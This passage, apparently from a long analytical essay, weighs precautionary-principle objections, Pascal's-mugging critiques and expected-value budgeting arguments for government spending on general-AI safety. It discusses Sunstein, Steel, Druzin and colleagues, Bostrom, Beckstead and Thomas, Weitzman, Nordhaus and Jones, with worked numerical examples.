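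Gardiner's version of maximin is therefore of limited use for AI. Research and testing require people to give up little enough to meet his condition about gains, but they cannot guarantee that the worst will not happen. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed might provide that guarantee while it lasted, but people would have to give up gains they care about a great deal.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every choice, including the choice to do nothing. He defines strong versions as those that require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He grants that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility. But regulation usually carries plausible risks too. If a country bans nuclear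 power because of the chance of an accident, it may burn more coal.

A regulation can cause deaths through its cost alone, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein discusses a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. By a low-end estimate, every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one death, so the limit could have caused nearly 30. Sunstein does not endorse that estimate, and the limit might also have saved more than 100 lives a year. But a strong precautionary principle would forbid both adopting the limit, because it might cause deaths, and rejecting it, because it might prevent them.

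At the same rate, the illustrative AI programme would cause about 14,000 deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it saved 205,000 lives in expectation, but that figure comes from p, q and r, the probabilities that a precautionary principle is supposed to do without. The objection applies more directly to a ban on general AI, which might prevent a catastrophe but might also cause millions of deaths by delaying cures.

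Sunstein argues that people often fail to notice the conflict because they look at only some of a decision's effects. A new technology that harms people attracts more attention than an old disease that it could have cured. This is a fair warning to anyone who worries about AI, but it does not show that the risks on each side are equal. Defenders of precaution reply that most versions of the principle require a serious threat, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are often very unequal.

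Martin Peterson made a more formal version of the charge in 2006, arguing that every serious precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* (2017) replies that one of these conditions is doubtful if some losses cannot be weighed against others. Aldred also thinks the worst outcomes cannot be weighed against others.

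Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues for one of them: when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. For AI, this could mean funding inspectors and emergency plans now, so that a government could act quickly if it found a danger. This principle applies the idea of option value and has the same limits.

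His other principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay too long when a precaution has immediate costs and its benefits come much later. And regulators may face uncertainty rather than risk. All three could apply to AI, though the first two would be reasons to correct an expected-loss calculation rather than abandon it. Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve their goals and to consider the dangers that precautions create.

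Steel answers the charge of paralysis with a requirement he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To apply the principle, a government first decides what harm it wants to avoid, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence under which the principle meets the consistency requirement.

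If the harm is existential catastrophe and any conceivable story counts as evidence, a ban on general AI would fail the test of consistency, because one can also imagine a pandemic that kills everyone and that only a general AI could have stopped. If the government instead requires a mechanism that scientists have described in detail and that many experts find credible, fewer such stories count, and the ban might pass the test. Safety research would have to pass the same test, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have described a way it could make matters worse. But they offer this as a possibility, and there is less evidence for it than for the danger itself.

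Steel's method avoids paralysis partly by excluding some harms from the test of consistency. If someone dies because a ban delayed a cure, her death is not an existential catastrophe, so it does not count against the ban under that test. It counts only under efficiency, and only if a less harmful precaution would also meet the government's safety target. If the target is to eliminate the risk, testing does not meet it, and the principle favors the ban however many cures it delays. If the target is to reduce the risk by 1 percent, the principle favors testing. Steel's principle therefore leaves the choice between preparation and restriction to whoever sets the target.

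### Whether international law already requires regulation

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the danger of extinction already gives states a duty to regulate AI. They first argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, extending beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. Their second argument rests on the right to life, which nearly all states recognise. Courts and treaty bodies have interpreted it as requiring governments not to kill people and also to protect them from threats. The threat need not come from a person; the European Court of Human Rights, for example, has applied the right to natural disasters. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty would fall on the states that are supposed to control them.

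Many of the paper's own footnotes show that the status of the precautionary principle is less settled than this suggests. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. Some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer from a precautionary approach that the burden of proof should be reversed, though Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to reverse it for AI developers. They would keep AI products off the market until people fully understood the potential harms, including any existential threat. This is much closer to the World Charter for Nature than to Principle 15, so Sunstein's objection applies in full.

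The argument also depends on how much evidence triggers the duty, and the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite use different standards:

- Principle 15 requires "threats of serious or irreversible damage".
- The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, required "plausible indications of potential risks".
- The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, requires "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life.
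- The European Court of Human Rights, in cases about protecting a particular person from attack, requires a "real and immediate" risk.

General AI would fail the strictest of these standards because the danger is not immediate. Druzin and colleagues argue that it meets the standard in Principle 15 because many leading experts are increasingly worried. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

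A capability skeptic would object that experts' alarm shows what they believe but doesn't explain how a catastrophe would happen. Druzin and colleagues quote a plea for action on climate change that small island states made in the 1990s, but those states could at least point to gases that people were already emitting. Druzin and colleagues also claim that the AI community is united in expecting "paradigm-shifting" advances soon, which is hard to reconcile with the twenty-year timelines of Marcus and LeCun.

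It is also unclear whether a danger so far off would be enough. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 decision in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to Australian islanders from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The case shows that a threat need not be imminent to be considered. But the committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about general AI, but it would have to use the time to protect people.

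Skeptics would disagree with one another about whether AI risk meets the lower standards. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to require a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched fantasy. Pinker would presumably say that most doom scenarios fail this test. Fergusq would say that a technology nobody knows how to build gives no plausible indication of anything. LeCun is trying to build humanlike AI, so he can hardly call its arrival a fantasy, but he could deny that it would threaten humanity. Marcus would find it hardest to deny that the test is met, at least for dangers short of extinction, because present systems already worry him.

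Replacing a probability with a word like "plausible" does not end the dispute, because people must still decide what is plausible. The philosopher David Resnik says a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. On his definition, a skeptic could grant that extinction by AI is plausible and still give it a one-in-a-million chance. If "plausible" requires a higher probability than that, the skeptic and Druzin and colleagues must still argue about how likely extinction is.

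A skeptic could more easily accept that international law *allows* a government to act. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if that opinion is "qualified and respected". A skeptic who thinks Bengio is mistaken about AI could still agree that his opinion meets that description.

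The duty that Druzin and colleagues defend would require states to keep assessing the risk and to maintain laws and agencies able to deal with it, but the courts usually let states choose the means. Druzin and colleagues suggest including licensing and supervision, and leave the details to others. A government could begin with the assessment, which a skeptic could support as a way to find out whether she is right.

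## Whether the argument is Pascal's wager again

A skeptic can agree that governments should assess the danger from general AI and still suspect a trick in the argument for preparing against it. According to that argument, her doubt that the danger is real hardly matters because the stakes are so high. People have used the same reasoning to defend religious belief, as in Pascal's wager, and philosophers have used it to show how a thief could persuade a very rational man to hand over his wallet.

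### The wager, the mugger and the pint

Blaise Pascal argued in his *Pensées* (1670) that people should believe in God however unlikely they think God's existence is. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness and unbelievers suffer eternally. If God doesn't exist, believers lose only some time and some pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even a tiny chance that God exists outweighs those losses.

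The wager's infinite reward is a problem because half of infinity is no larger than a trillionth of it, so the calculation gives the same answer to someone nearly sure that God exists and someone nearly sure that he doesn't. Other gods are also possible. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If every god offers an infinite reward, the offers cancel out.

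Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. An AI that strictly multiplied stakes by probability might therefore pay the stranger, even though a person would dismiss the threat.

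Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back the next day with ten times whatever is in Pascal's wallet. When Pascal says that perhaps 1 stranger in 1,000 would keep such a promise, the mugger offers 2,000 times the money instead. Pascal sensibly answers that he is much less likely to keep the larger promise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can add any number of happy days to Pascal's life. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would keep any promise he made, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is

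1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake was to settle on one probability for every promise, however extravagant, just after explaining why bigger promises deserve less trust. Yudkowsky himself thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause a problem, because he would give a stranger's claim to magic powers less than a 1 in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true.

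In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer is developing a vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant can save humanity by buying him a pint. The descendant gives the plague story a 1 in a billion chance of being true and, if there is a plague, the brewery story a 1 in a million chance, which makes 1 in a quadrillion for both. But if humanity survives, 10 quadrillion people may live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

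### Stakes and odds in the case of AI

Some arguments about AI do resemble the original wager. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, by the philosopher Derek Leben, treats human extinction as an infinite loss, so any plausible chance of it outweighs every finite benefit of AI. Someone who reasons this way has no grounds for preferring a 1 percent risk of extinction to a 50 percent risk, since both give an infinite expected loss.

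The asymmetric-stakes argument does not depend on an infinite loss. In the illustrative calculation, L is $8,200 trillion, the value of everyone now alive at $1 million each. Nobody can raise that figure by telling a more frightening story, because extinction already includes everyone. Limiting the stakes does not fully protect against a mugger, however. With only the present population at stake, the pint in Balfour's story would still be worth about $8, more than its price. If Pascal's descendant had been ten times more skeptical, the pint would have been worth 82 cents to him and he could have kept his money. With 10 quadrillion future people at stake, he would have needed to be millions of times more skeptical to refuse.

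The usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog *Thing of Things*, reports that people who work in AI safety put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes at 99. The essayist thinks they are too pessimistic and, if forced to pick a number, would say perhaps 1 percent. Even 1 percent is an ordinary probability. About that share of people speak Korean natively, and about the same share have coeliac disease.

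Bengio thinks extinction would be so bad that risks of it deserve special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He wants research that might rule the danger out, whereas the mugger wants Pascal to pay because Pascal can't be sure the story is false.

Yudkowsky, one of the people most alarmed about AI, also rejects Pascalian arguments for reducing existential risk. He has said he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now apply it to any proposal with high stakes, even when the probability is not low. He thinks anyone whose plan has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future should look for one with a better chance.

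These replies work only if the probability is ordinary. Capability skeptics who put it far lower reject that premise, and Thorstad's objection to assuming "at least 1 percent" applies here too. The *Thing of Things* essay concludes that uncertainty about extinction justifies heavy-handed regulation, including a ban on deploying advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. It reaches that conclusion too quickly, because an ordinary probability is only a reason to calculate whether a given precaution is worthwhile, just as the householder's 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire justified a smoke alarm but not a stone house.

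People also take precautions against risks much smaller than 1 percent. A jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours, but engineers still design airliners to fly on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure that most of them will never see. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers track asteroids, although the chance of a planet-killing impact in any century is between one in a million and one in ten million. Some people who work on existential risk therefore use one in a million as a cautious threshold, and consider it ordinary prudence to guard against any risk at least that high. The 1 in 400 chance of catastrophe in the illustrative calculation is 2,500 times that threshold.

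### Opposite catastrophes

Something like the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager can apply to precautions. Neil Manson uses the name "catastrophe principle" for a version of the precautionary principle that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes his objection that the remedy could also lead to a catastrophe. Cutting the use of fossil fuels might prevent disastrous warming, but it might also wreck the world economy, which might lead to a nuclear war and a nuclear winter that nobody survives. The principle would then both require the cut and forbid it, because either choice could lead to a catastrophe.

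Leben sets a similar opposing danger against the danger from AI. Humanity may one day face a threat that it can survive only with the help of a superintelligent AI, in which case never building one would be fatal. He treats this as a second infinite loss, which cancels out the first if both are plausible. That leaves only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that people should build it.

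Finite losses cancel out only if they are equally likely. Suppose that building general AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, while never building it has a 1 percent chance of leaving humanity helpless against something else. Building it then raises the risk by 4 percentage points, an expected loss of 328 million lives. If the two probabilities were swapped, building it would lower the risk by the same amount. Leben's argument therefore doesn't justify ignoring these dangers, though it is a good reason to estimate both.

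His objection is also stronger against a permanent ban than against preparation. If a government pays for safety tests, people can still build a general AI in time to help with a later threat. A ten-year ban would leave humanity without general AI's help only for that decade, and the chance that a planet-killing asteroid arrives in that time is at most about one in ten million. Pandemics and nuclear war are more likely, though general AI could cause either as well as prevent it.

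Evidence can separate a serious danger from an imaginary one. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin contrasts philosophers, who are free to invent gods with strange motives, with safety engineers at nuclear power plants, who don't have that freedom. If someone imagines a second cooling pump causing a meltdown, an engineer asks how it would do so and how often similar pumps have failed before deciding whether to add it. But Turner and Hartzell warn against asking for too much evidence, since a precautionary principle that requires near-proof no longer helps when the science is uncertain.

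In the pub, Pascal's descendant tries to escape the mugger's argument by inventing opposite catastrophes. The mugger has told him not to drive to a shop near a diplomatic building, because he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. He replies that this shop's packaging is a calming blue, while the other shop's bright orange might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. The mugger points out that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference should decide where he shops. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts 10 quadrillion future lives, because a difference of one in a quadrillion is then worth ten lives. If only people alive now count, the same difference is worth about $8, which is hardly enough to justify estimating it.

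### The chance of making a difference

Even if a catastrophe is fairly likely, the argument for acting to prevent it can still be Pascalian if the action is very unlikely to make a difference. In a thought experiment from April 2026, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley promises a woman that he will make it land heads if she gives him her wallet. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. He replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50 percent. But she would be foolish to pay him, because giving him her wallet is very unlikely to change how the coin lands.

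A reader of the *Thing of Things* essay who works in AI safety raised the same difficulty there, writing that even if the risk of extinction is not vanishingly small, a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

The illustrative calculation has the same gap. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 400, but the $100 billion programme has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of averting one. If a researcher is responsible for a ten-thousandth of what the programme achieves, the chance that her work averts the catastrophe is 1 in 400 million.

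One researcher has only a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, but her share of the cost is also small. The programme spends $10 million on her salary, computers and support over ten years. Her work saves 20.5 lives in expectation, worth $20.5 million at $1 million each, so the benefit is about twice the cost, the same ratio as for the whole programme. If people should weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability, dividing the programme among ten thousand researchers doesn't change the case for it. The objection therefore works only if a chance as small as hers should get less than proportional weight.

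The researcher's work could also do harm. People who work in AI safety often think that some respected projects in the field are making a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. If she has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal damage, her expected benefit falls by four fifths, from $20.5 million to $4.1 million, which is less than half of what her work costs. The case for her work then fails on an ordinary expected-value calculation, without any special rule about small probabilities.

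### Whole policies and individual shares

One person's vote almost certainly changes nothing. In an election with ten million voters, the chance that a single vote decides the result may be between one in ten million and one in a million, depending on how close the race is. If the chance is one in ten million, and a victory for the better party would be worth $500 to each of twenty million residents, one vote is worth $1,000 to the public on average. A voter who ignored every chance below one in a million would still stay at home, and if all the party's supporters did the same, it would certainly lose.

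Seat belts raise the same question within one person's life. Suppose a belt has a 1 in 20 million chance of saving a driver's life on any one trip, and she makes 40,000 trips. If she ignores the risk each time because it is so small, she accepts about a 1 in 500 chance of dying because she wasn't wearing a belt. It makes much more sense for her to decide once, for all her trips, whether to wear one.

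These examples suggest that a government should judge an AI safety programme as a whole, since that is what it decides whether to fund. The relevant chance is then 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times higher than the one-in-a-million line. An individual researcher's chance is 400 times below that line, but the same is true of many accepted precautions when they are divided into small enough parts. A pilot's briefing before a single flight is extremely unlikely to prevent a crash, yet passengers would object if she skipped it on the grounds that it was a Pascal's mugging.

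In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao gives a more general reason to look beyond single choices. He argues that if people consider each choice as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. Good and bad luck tend to even out over many separate gambles. This reduces the risk for someone whose charitable gifts go towards work on malaria, pandemics and asteroids as well as AI. It reduces the risk much less within the AI programme, because the success of all ten thousand researchers depends on the same few facts. If general AI never arrives, none of their work prevents a catastrophe.

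AI safety does differ from the mugger's offer, however, when the shares are added up. If ten thousand people each gave Bostrom's mugger a wallet, the chance that he was telling the truth would still be 1 in 10 quadrillion. When ten thousand researchers each do their share, the chance of averting a catastrophe rises from 1 in 400 million to 1 in 40,000, and a perfect remedy would raise it to 1 in 400. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. He points out that one more dollar only slightly improves any large project's chance of success, and he would call the project Pascalian only if its overall chance were tiny.

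An individual still can't assume that the whole project will go ahead. A vote for a candidate with no other supporters is wasted, and a researcher who joins a programme that needs ten thousand people and gets fifty may achieve nothing. Her work provides a ten-thousandth of the total benefit only if the others take part, or if each part of the work is useful on its own. A government that can fund the whole programme has less reason to worry about this than a person choosing a career.

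### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a prize, provided the prize is large enough. Bostrom's Pascal is a fanatic in this sense. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something else that is hard to believe.

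Suppose a woman is certain to live another ten happy years. Someone offers her a 99 percent chance of ten times as many years instead. She accepts, and he keeps repeating the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.99. Each trade looks excellent, but after 1,375 of them she has exchanged ten certain years for a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginably long life.

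Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices must allow at least one of three responses. On a "reckless" theory, the whole exchange is worth making, and so are others like it with even smaller chances. On a "timid" theory, she can stop at some point, though she then turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a "non-transitive" theory, every trade is worth making, but she doesn't end up better off than she started. This means giving up transitivity, the rule that someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Beckstead and Thomas also describe negative versions, with terrible losses instead of prizes.

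Everyday examples can make both recklessness and timidity look foolish. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paradox, calls it unreasonably timid to stay home without toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. But it would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party tomorrow because your lottery ticket might win.

Some people accept the reckless conclusion. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, an October 2025 survey of the options, includes the view that there are "no Pascal's muggings, only bad bets". On this view, Pascal should keep his wallet only if the mugger's offer is poor value, and low odds alone are no reason to refuse. The survey lists logical contradictions and very strange conclusions among the view's drawbacks.

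Most of this dispute need not affect the asymmetric-stakes argument. The argument is for spending money on a 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing a fixed loss, and a person can accept that trade without agreeing to the next 1,375. If she counts only the present population, the trades also have to stop, because no larger loss is left to prevent.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a timid solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero before calculating anything. The mugger's promises are then worth nothing, however large they are. Monton named the rule Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in the early eighteenth century.

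Ignoring every chance below a fixed threshold has absurd results, as Pruss (2022) shows with a game in *How to discount small probabilities*. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and, say, ten million, and the player wins that many dollars. The average prize is about $5 million, and the most she can lose is one dollar. But each number has a chance of less than one in ten million, so if she treats every chance below one in a million as zero, she has no outcomes left and no reason to play. Pruss thinks the rule can be repaired and suggests how, but *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any method of deciding which small chances to ignore leads either to new fanatical conclusions or to circular preferences.

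Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies several related problems with ignoring chances below a threshold such as one in a million. One is that what people ignore depends on how they describe the possibilities. The 1 in 400 chance of an AI catastrophe over twenty years is far above the threshold, but the chance on any particular day is only about 1 in 2.9 million, so someone who considered each day separately could ignore them all. Another is that people stop caring about differences below the threshold. A company choosing between a system with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone and one with a 1 in 2 billion chance would have no reason to choose the safer one, even if it cost nothing extra.

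The source of a small probability may also matter. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of winning a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. A person could accept the lottery's odds and still round down a credence that is little more than a guess. This weakens the comparison with jet engines and seat belts, because people have measured those risks, while the 1 in 40,000 chance that the AI programme succeeds comes from three guesses.

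People who choose among guesses have another reason for caution, which the *Thing of Things* essay calls the optimizer's curse. Suppose a funder compares twenty research projects that would each remove 1 percent of the risk, but her estimates may be ten times too high or too low. The project that looks best is probably one she has badly overestimated. The more speculative the projects are, the further she should expect her chosen project to fall short of her estimate.

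This is a reason to lower r, but not to set it to zero. If p, q and r in the illustrative calculation are each three times too high, the programme's chance of success falls to about 1 in 1.1 million, just below a one-in-a-million threshold. But at those values the programme would not be worth its cost even without a threshold.

### Which versions survive

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would reduce existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They assume that the money would avert at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If they are right, the spending saves an expected 82,000 of the people now alive, at about $12,000 each. The illustrative programme costs about $490,000 per expected life saved, roughly forty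 times as much. But their 1 percent is an assumption too, and there is no record of averted AI catastrophes to compare it with.

Whether these figures survive a threshold depends on how high it is and which chance people compare with it:

| Event | Chance | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 1 in 1 million? | Above 1 in 10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives and causes a catastrophe | 1 in 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
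| The $100 billion programme averts it | 1 in 40,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion averts it | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One researcher's share averts it | 1 in 400 million | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | No | No | No |

If the threshold for ignoring a probability were one in a million, a government could fund either programme, but a researcher who considered only her own share could not justify joining. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, even the government could not fund them, and it would also have to give up many of the precautions that keep airliners safe. A threshold low enough to count one researcher's share would still rule out paying Pascal's mugger.

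The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism either. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she rejects three arguments to the contrary: that existential risks are too unlikely to matter, that the future will be too small once people ignore unlikely events such as space settlement, and that nobody has a large enough chance of making a difference. The second is less of a problem for the asymmetric-stakes argument, which does not need to count future people. The other two apply to it directly, and its defenders have to answer them with estimates of p, q and r.

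A skeptic who puts p at one in a million can reject the $100 billion programme on an ordinary expected-value calculation. If she accepts 5 percent for q and 1 percent for r, the programme's chance of success is 1 in 2 billion and its expected benefit is about $4 million. A defender might add the 10 quadrillion future people from Balfour's pub, which would raise the expected benefit to 5 million lives, or $5 trillion. The chance of success would still be 1 in 2 billion, because the defender has offered no new evidence about AI. This version of the argument does resemble a Pascal's mugging, and a skeptic who disregards chances below one in a million could reject it however many future people the defender added.

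## Whether the argument justifies unlimited spending

One objection to the asymmetric-stakes argument is that it has no stopping point, so no budget would ever be too large. Adding 10 quadrillion future people to the calculation raised the value of a nearly hopeless programme from $4 million to $5 trillion, and anyone can repeat that step. If a government hesitates to spend $5 trillion on AI safety, a defender of the argument can suppose that humanity will settle other planets, multiply the loss by a million and ask for more.

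Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but they write that one version of the argument, which appeals to future generations, "overshoots" and would justify unlimited spending. A government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelming could pay researchers large salaries to work on something less dangerous, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilization. It could cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

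### Infinite stakes and the dismal theorem

Economists debated an extreme form of this problem when discussing climate change. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the "dismal theorem", which holds that under certain conditions the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then sets no limit on what people should pay to avoid the catastrophe.

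The theorem depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become worse. Suppose each tenfold increase in severity halves a disaster's probability. Each step then adds five times as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total grows without limit. If each step instead made a disaster twenty times less likely, it would add half as much as the step before, and the total would be finite. Distributions in which extreme outcomes become rare only slowly have "fat tails".

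Weitzman (2009) explains in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that ignorance makes the tails of a probability distribution fatter. A scientist who knows the average and spread of a bell curve can be confident that very extreme results almost never happen. If she has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, the true spread may be larger than her estimate, so she has to give extreme results a higher probability. Past data cannot settle how likely extreme disasters are, because they contain few or none. This applies at least as much to general AI as to the climate, since nobody has observed a general AI.

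William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem applied to far fewer cases. After a first reply in 2009, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a simpler version to show what it requires. Economists often measure welfare with the formula

U(c) = c^(1−a) ÷ (1−a),

where c is consumption and a, which is greater than 1 here, measures how much people dislike risk. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^b, so that a smaller b means a fatter tail. Expected welfare is finite only if b + 2 is greater than a. It is finite if a is 2.5 and b is 1.5, but infinitely negative if a is 3.5 and b is 1. A fat tail is therefore not enough by itself. People must also dislike risk strongly, and their welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero.

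Nordhaus finds that last condition unrealistic. He imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of an impact is 10 to the power of minus one million. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention would ruin them, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the size of the loss would not affect what people should do.

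Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but he objected that people can remove the infinity only by choosing a limit they can't justify well, and that the answer then depends heavily on that limit. For AI, the choice is mostly whom to count. The loss is $8,200 trillion if only people now alive count, and future generations could make it thousands of times larger. Both figures are finite, but Weitzman's objection would still apply if the best budget rose in proportion to the loss.

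### When to stop spending

The best budget rises much more slowly than the stakes, because safety spending becomes less effective as it grows. The first researchers can take the most promising projects, and later ones have less risk left to remove. People should stop spending when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose the expected loss is E if nobody spends anything, and that spending s reduces it to E × exp(−s/k). The constant k measures how expensive the risk is to remove: every k dollars cuts the remaining risk by about 63 percent. Society bears both the spending and the expected loss that remains, so it should minimise

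E × exp(−s/k) + s.

One more dollar reduces the first term by (E/k) × exp(−s/k) dollars. The best budget is the one at which this equals 1, which gives

s = k × ln(E/k),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the illustrative calculation, a 1 in 400 chance of losing $8,200 trillion makes E $20.5 trillion. If k is $10 trillion, the first $100 billion removes about 1 percent of the risk, as before. The best budget is then about $7.2 trillion, or 72 times the illustrative programme, and it removes just over half of the risk.

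If the stakes are a thousand times larger, the best budget rises about tenfold, to about $76 trillion. If E is less than k, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss. With the other figures unchanged, that happens when p is below 2.4 percent, the same break-even probability as before. Someone who puts p at 3 percent should support a budget of about $2.1 trillion, and someone certain that general AI is coming should support about $37 trillion.

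The effectiveness of the research can matter more than the stakes:

| Share of the risk that the first $100 billion removes | k | Best budget | Best budget if the stakes are 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | $1 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $76 trillion |
| 0.5% | $20 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $139 trillion |
| 0.1% | $100 trillion | none | $532 trillion |

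If only people alive today count, very effective research needs less money because it soon removes most of the danger, and very ineffective research warrants none. With stakes a thousand times larger, the least effective research gets the largest budget, equal to about seventeen years of American output. The objection therefore holds when the stakes are enormous and the research does little to reduce the danger. The formula somewhat overstates the budget in that case, because it treats every dollar as equally valuable, whereas people who have already given up most of their income would miss the next dollar much more.

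### Jones's estimate for the United States

Charles Jones allows for that effect in the most detailed estimate so far. He begins with Covid-19, which he treats as a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing their economic activity to avoid it. Since many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, Jones suggests that spending a similar amount to reduce it could be worthwhile. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. A capability skeptic could point out another difference, that the virus was already killing people when Americans began to stay at home.

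Jones's calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend on small risk reductions that together save one life in expectation. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million. Economists estimate it from what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and from how much more employers must pay for dangerous work. The $10 million Jones uses is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

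In Jones's model, people decide what share of their income to spend on safety over a period that ends with a single chance of extinction. Spending has diminishing returns of the kind described above, but part of the risk is impossible to remove. In his main case:

- The period lasts ten years, and the chance of extinction is 1 percent if people spend nothing.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
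- Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The model then gives a best budget of 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones changes one assumption at a time to see how much each matters:

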